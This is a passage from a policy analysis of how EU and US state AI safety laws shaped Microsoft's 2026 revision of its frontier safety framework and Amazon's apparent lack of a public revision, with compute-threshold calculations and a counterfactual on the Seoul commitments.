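The change removes a safeguard for smaller models, because Microsoft dropped the condition that covered any model its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities. MAI-Thinking-1 used roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP before its final stages of training. It probably fell below the EU figure unless those stages added nearly half as much again, so Microsoft may not have had to screen it. That could explain why its technical report contains no screening result.

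Microsoft has also made its voluntary policy depend on decisions by lawmakers. If a parliament raised the compute threshold in its law or repealed the law, the framework could cover fewer models even if Microsoft didn't revise it.

The rule on fine-tuning follows guidelines from the European Commission, which use the same one-third share to decide when a company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the result. If Microsoft doesn't know how much compute went into the original model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. This rule brings some models built on other companies' work into the framework for the first time. But the threshold is high, since Microsoft would have to use about half as much compute for fine-tuning as it used for the main pre-training run of MAI-Thinking-1. A developer can make a model much better at one dangerous task,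 such as finding software flaws, with far less compute.

#### Less frequent checks

Microsoft now repeats the deeper assessment only if a released model's risk profile changes materially, for instance because customers can newly fine-tune it. Suppose a model receives a medium cyber rating in March, and in September outside researchers publish a way of linking several copies that makes such models much better at attacks. Microsoft would still run its general benchmarks every six months, and these might reveal the improvement, but it would no longer have a fixed date for retesting the model's cyber abilities.

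Microsoft attributes this change to "emerging industry standards", not to law. The six-monthly tests were one of the better features of version 1, and Stelling and colleagues had given the company credit for them, but Microsoft gave them up when other companies' practice allowed it to.

Microsoft's framework calls for a yearly review, which matches what SB 53 requires. Microsoft may review it more often, and in 2025 it had promised to, so the laws appear to have limited what it promised here as well as setting a minimum. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. For Microsoft, a public finding that it broke the law would matter more than the fine, which is trivial for a company its size.

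Other changes are improvements. Microsoft now models how each capability could lead to harm, considering who might attack, what obstacles they would face and how severe the harm would be. This fills a gap Stelling and colleagues found in version 1. Staff independent of the model's developers decide when to bring in outside testers.

#### What the revision says about version 1

The differences between Microsoft's 2025 and 2026 versions are what we would expect if law shaped the second but not the first. In 2026 Microsoft adopted the risks the EU specifies, the EU's fine-tuning rule and the laws' definitions of scope. It had adopted none of these in 2025, although drafts of some were available. Microsoft credited laws for the revision but still credited the Seoul commitments for the framework itself.

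Microsoft could hardly have cited the final Code or the two state laws in February 2025, before they existed, so its silence about them is less informative than the difference in contents.

Even the revision was not published close to a legal deadline. It links to a Microsoft post of 3 February 2026, so the company finished it at least 33 days after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic published its framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law applied. Microsoft may have had no deadline to meet, because SB 53 covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. Much of what Microsoft changed came from law, but the company seems to have timed the revision to the framework's first anniversary.

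Other companies also responded to the law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

### No public revision from Amazon

Amazon appears not to have revised its framework or published a separate one for SB 53 or the EU Code. METR's December 2025 list includes newer versions of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies but none of Amazon's. Krishna and colleagues were still using the 2025 text nearly four weeks after SB 53 took effect. AWS has published a *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, but it mainly describes training data and mentions severe risks only in a short passage on the tests of Nova Premier.

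Amazon would have to add to its 2025 text to satisfy either set of rules. The text doesn't cover loss of control, which is in both, or harmful manipulation, which is in the Code. In October 2025, Amazon told the OECD that it would maintain thresholds that account for "evolving and emerging threats", but it has announced no new ones.

SB 53 may simply not apply to Amazon yet. Its latest model, Ergo, uses 55 billion parameters at a time, so the number of training tokens needed to reach California's figure would be:

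10^26 ÷ (6 × 55 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^14, or 300 trillion

That is ten times as many as Microsoft used in the main run for MAI-Thinking-1, and Amazon is unlikely to have used that many. But Ergo would reach the EU's figure with 30 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a large model in 2026.

Microsoft and Amazon both signed the final Code in 2025. Signatories give their full framework to the Commission's AI Office. They only have to publish a summary, and only if doing so helps to manage a systemic risk. Amazon could therefore have written a new framework for Ergo and sent it to the AI Office without the public seeing it. Amazon has published no revision, so law has not yet changed its public promises, but this is weak evidence about its private compliance.

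### Where the laws stand in late 2026

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026, but some of its obligations start in 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

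The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In November, California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, sued OpenAI over a series of cybersecurity incidents. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Whatever the legal basis of that case, developers can no longer assume that California will leave AI safety to voluntary promises.

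Congress may override the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. One safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

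Obernolte followed this in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

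If Congress passed a bill like these, Microsoft and Amazon would probably still face a legal duty to manage severe risks. The federal definition would determine which of their models the duty covered and, under Microsoft's revised scope, might also determine which models its framework covered.

### If there had been no Seoul commitments

Even without the Seoul commitments, Microsoft would probably have needed a framework for European regulators within the year. Microsoft began testing MAI-1-preview publicly less than four weeks after the EU's duties for new models began, and the model probably used enough compute to come under the AI Act if the company offered it in Europe. A framework written for those regulators would have come six or seven months later than the real one.

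However, Microsoft would not have had to publish the framework in full. SB 53 requires publication, but it probably did not cover Microsoft even in late 2026. Microsoft might have published a framework anyway, because its closest competitors had and because it was planning more ambitious models after its new agreement with OpenAI in October 2025. It seems most likely that Microsoft would have published one by early 2026, about a year later than it actually did.

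Amazon's response to the law alone is harder to predict. Nova Premier was on sale before August 2025, so the EU would have given Amazon until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The next models that might have brought Amazon under the AI Act were the Nova 2 family, in December 2025, and Ergo, in December 2026. A framework prompted only by law would have come between ten months and nearly two years later than the actual one, and Amazon might not have published it. Amazon had also doubted in 2023 that scientists could measure dangerous capabilities well enough, so it had less reason than Microsoft to publish thresholds early.

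Mistral's record supports this caution about European law. The company signed the EU Code and sells large models in Europe, but four months after the EU's duties began, METR still did not count it among the companies with published frameworks.

These estimates assume that lawmakers would have written the same laws without Seoul. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the most demanding US state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. With fewer published frameworks to copy, California might have required less or acted later. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul, and SB 1047 had included a safety protocol since February 2024, so legislators already had the idea. The EU had also agreed on the AI Act before the summit. Seoul's absence would more likely have delayed or weakened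 the American requirement to publish than the European requirement to manage the risks.
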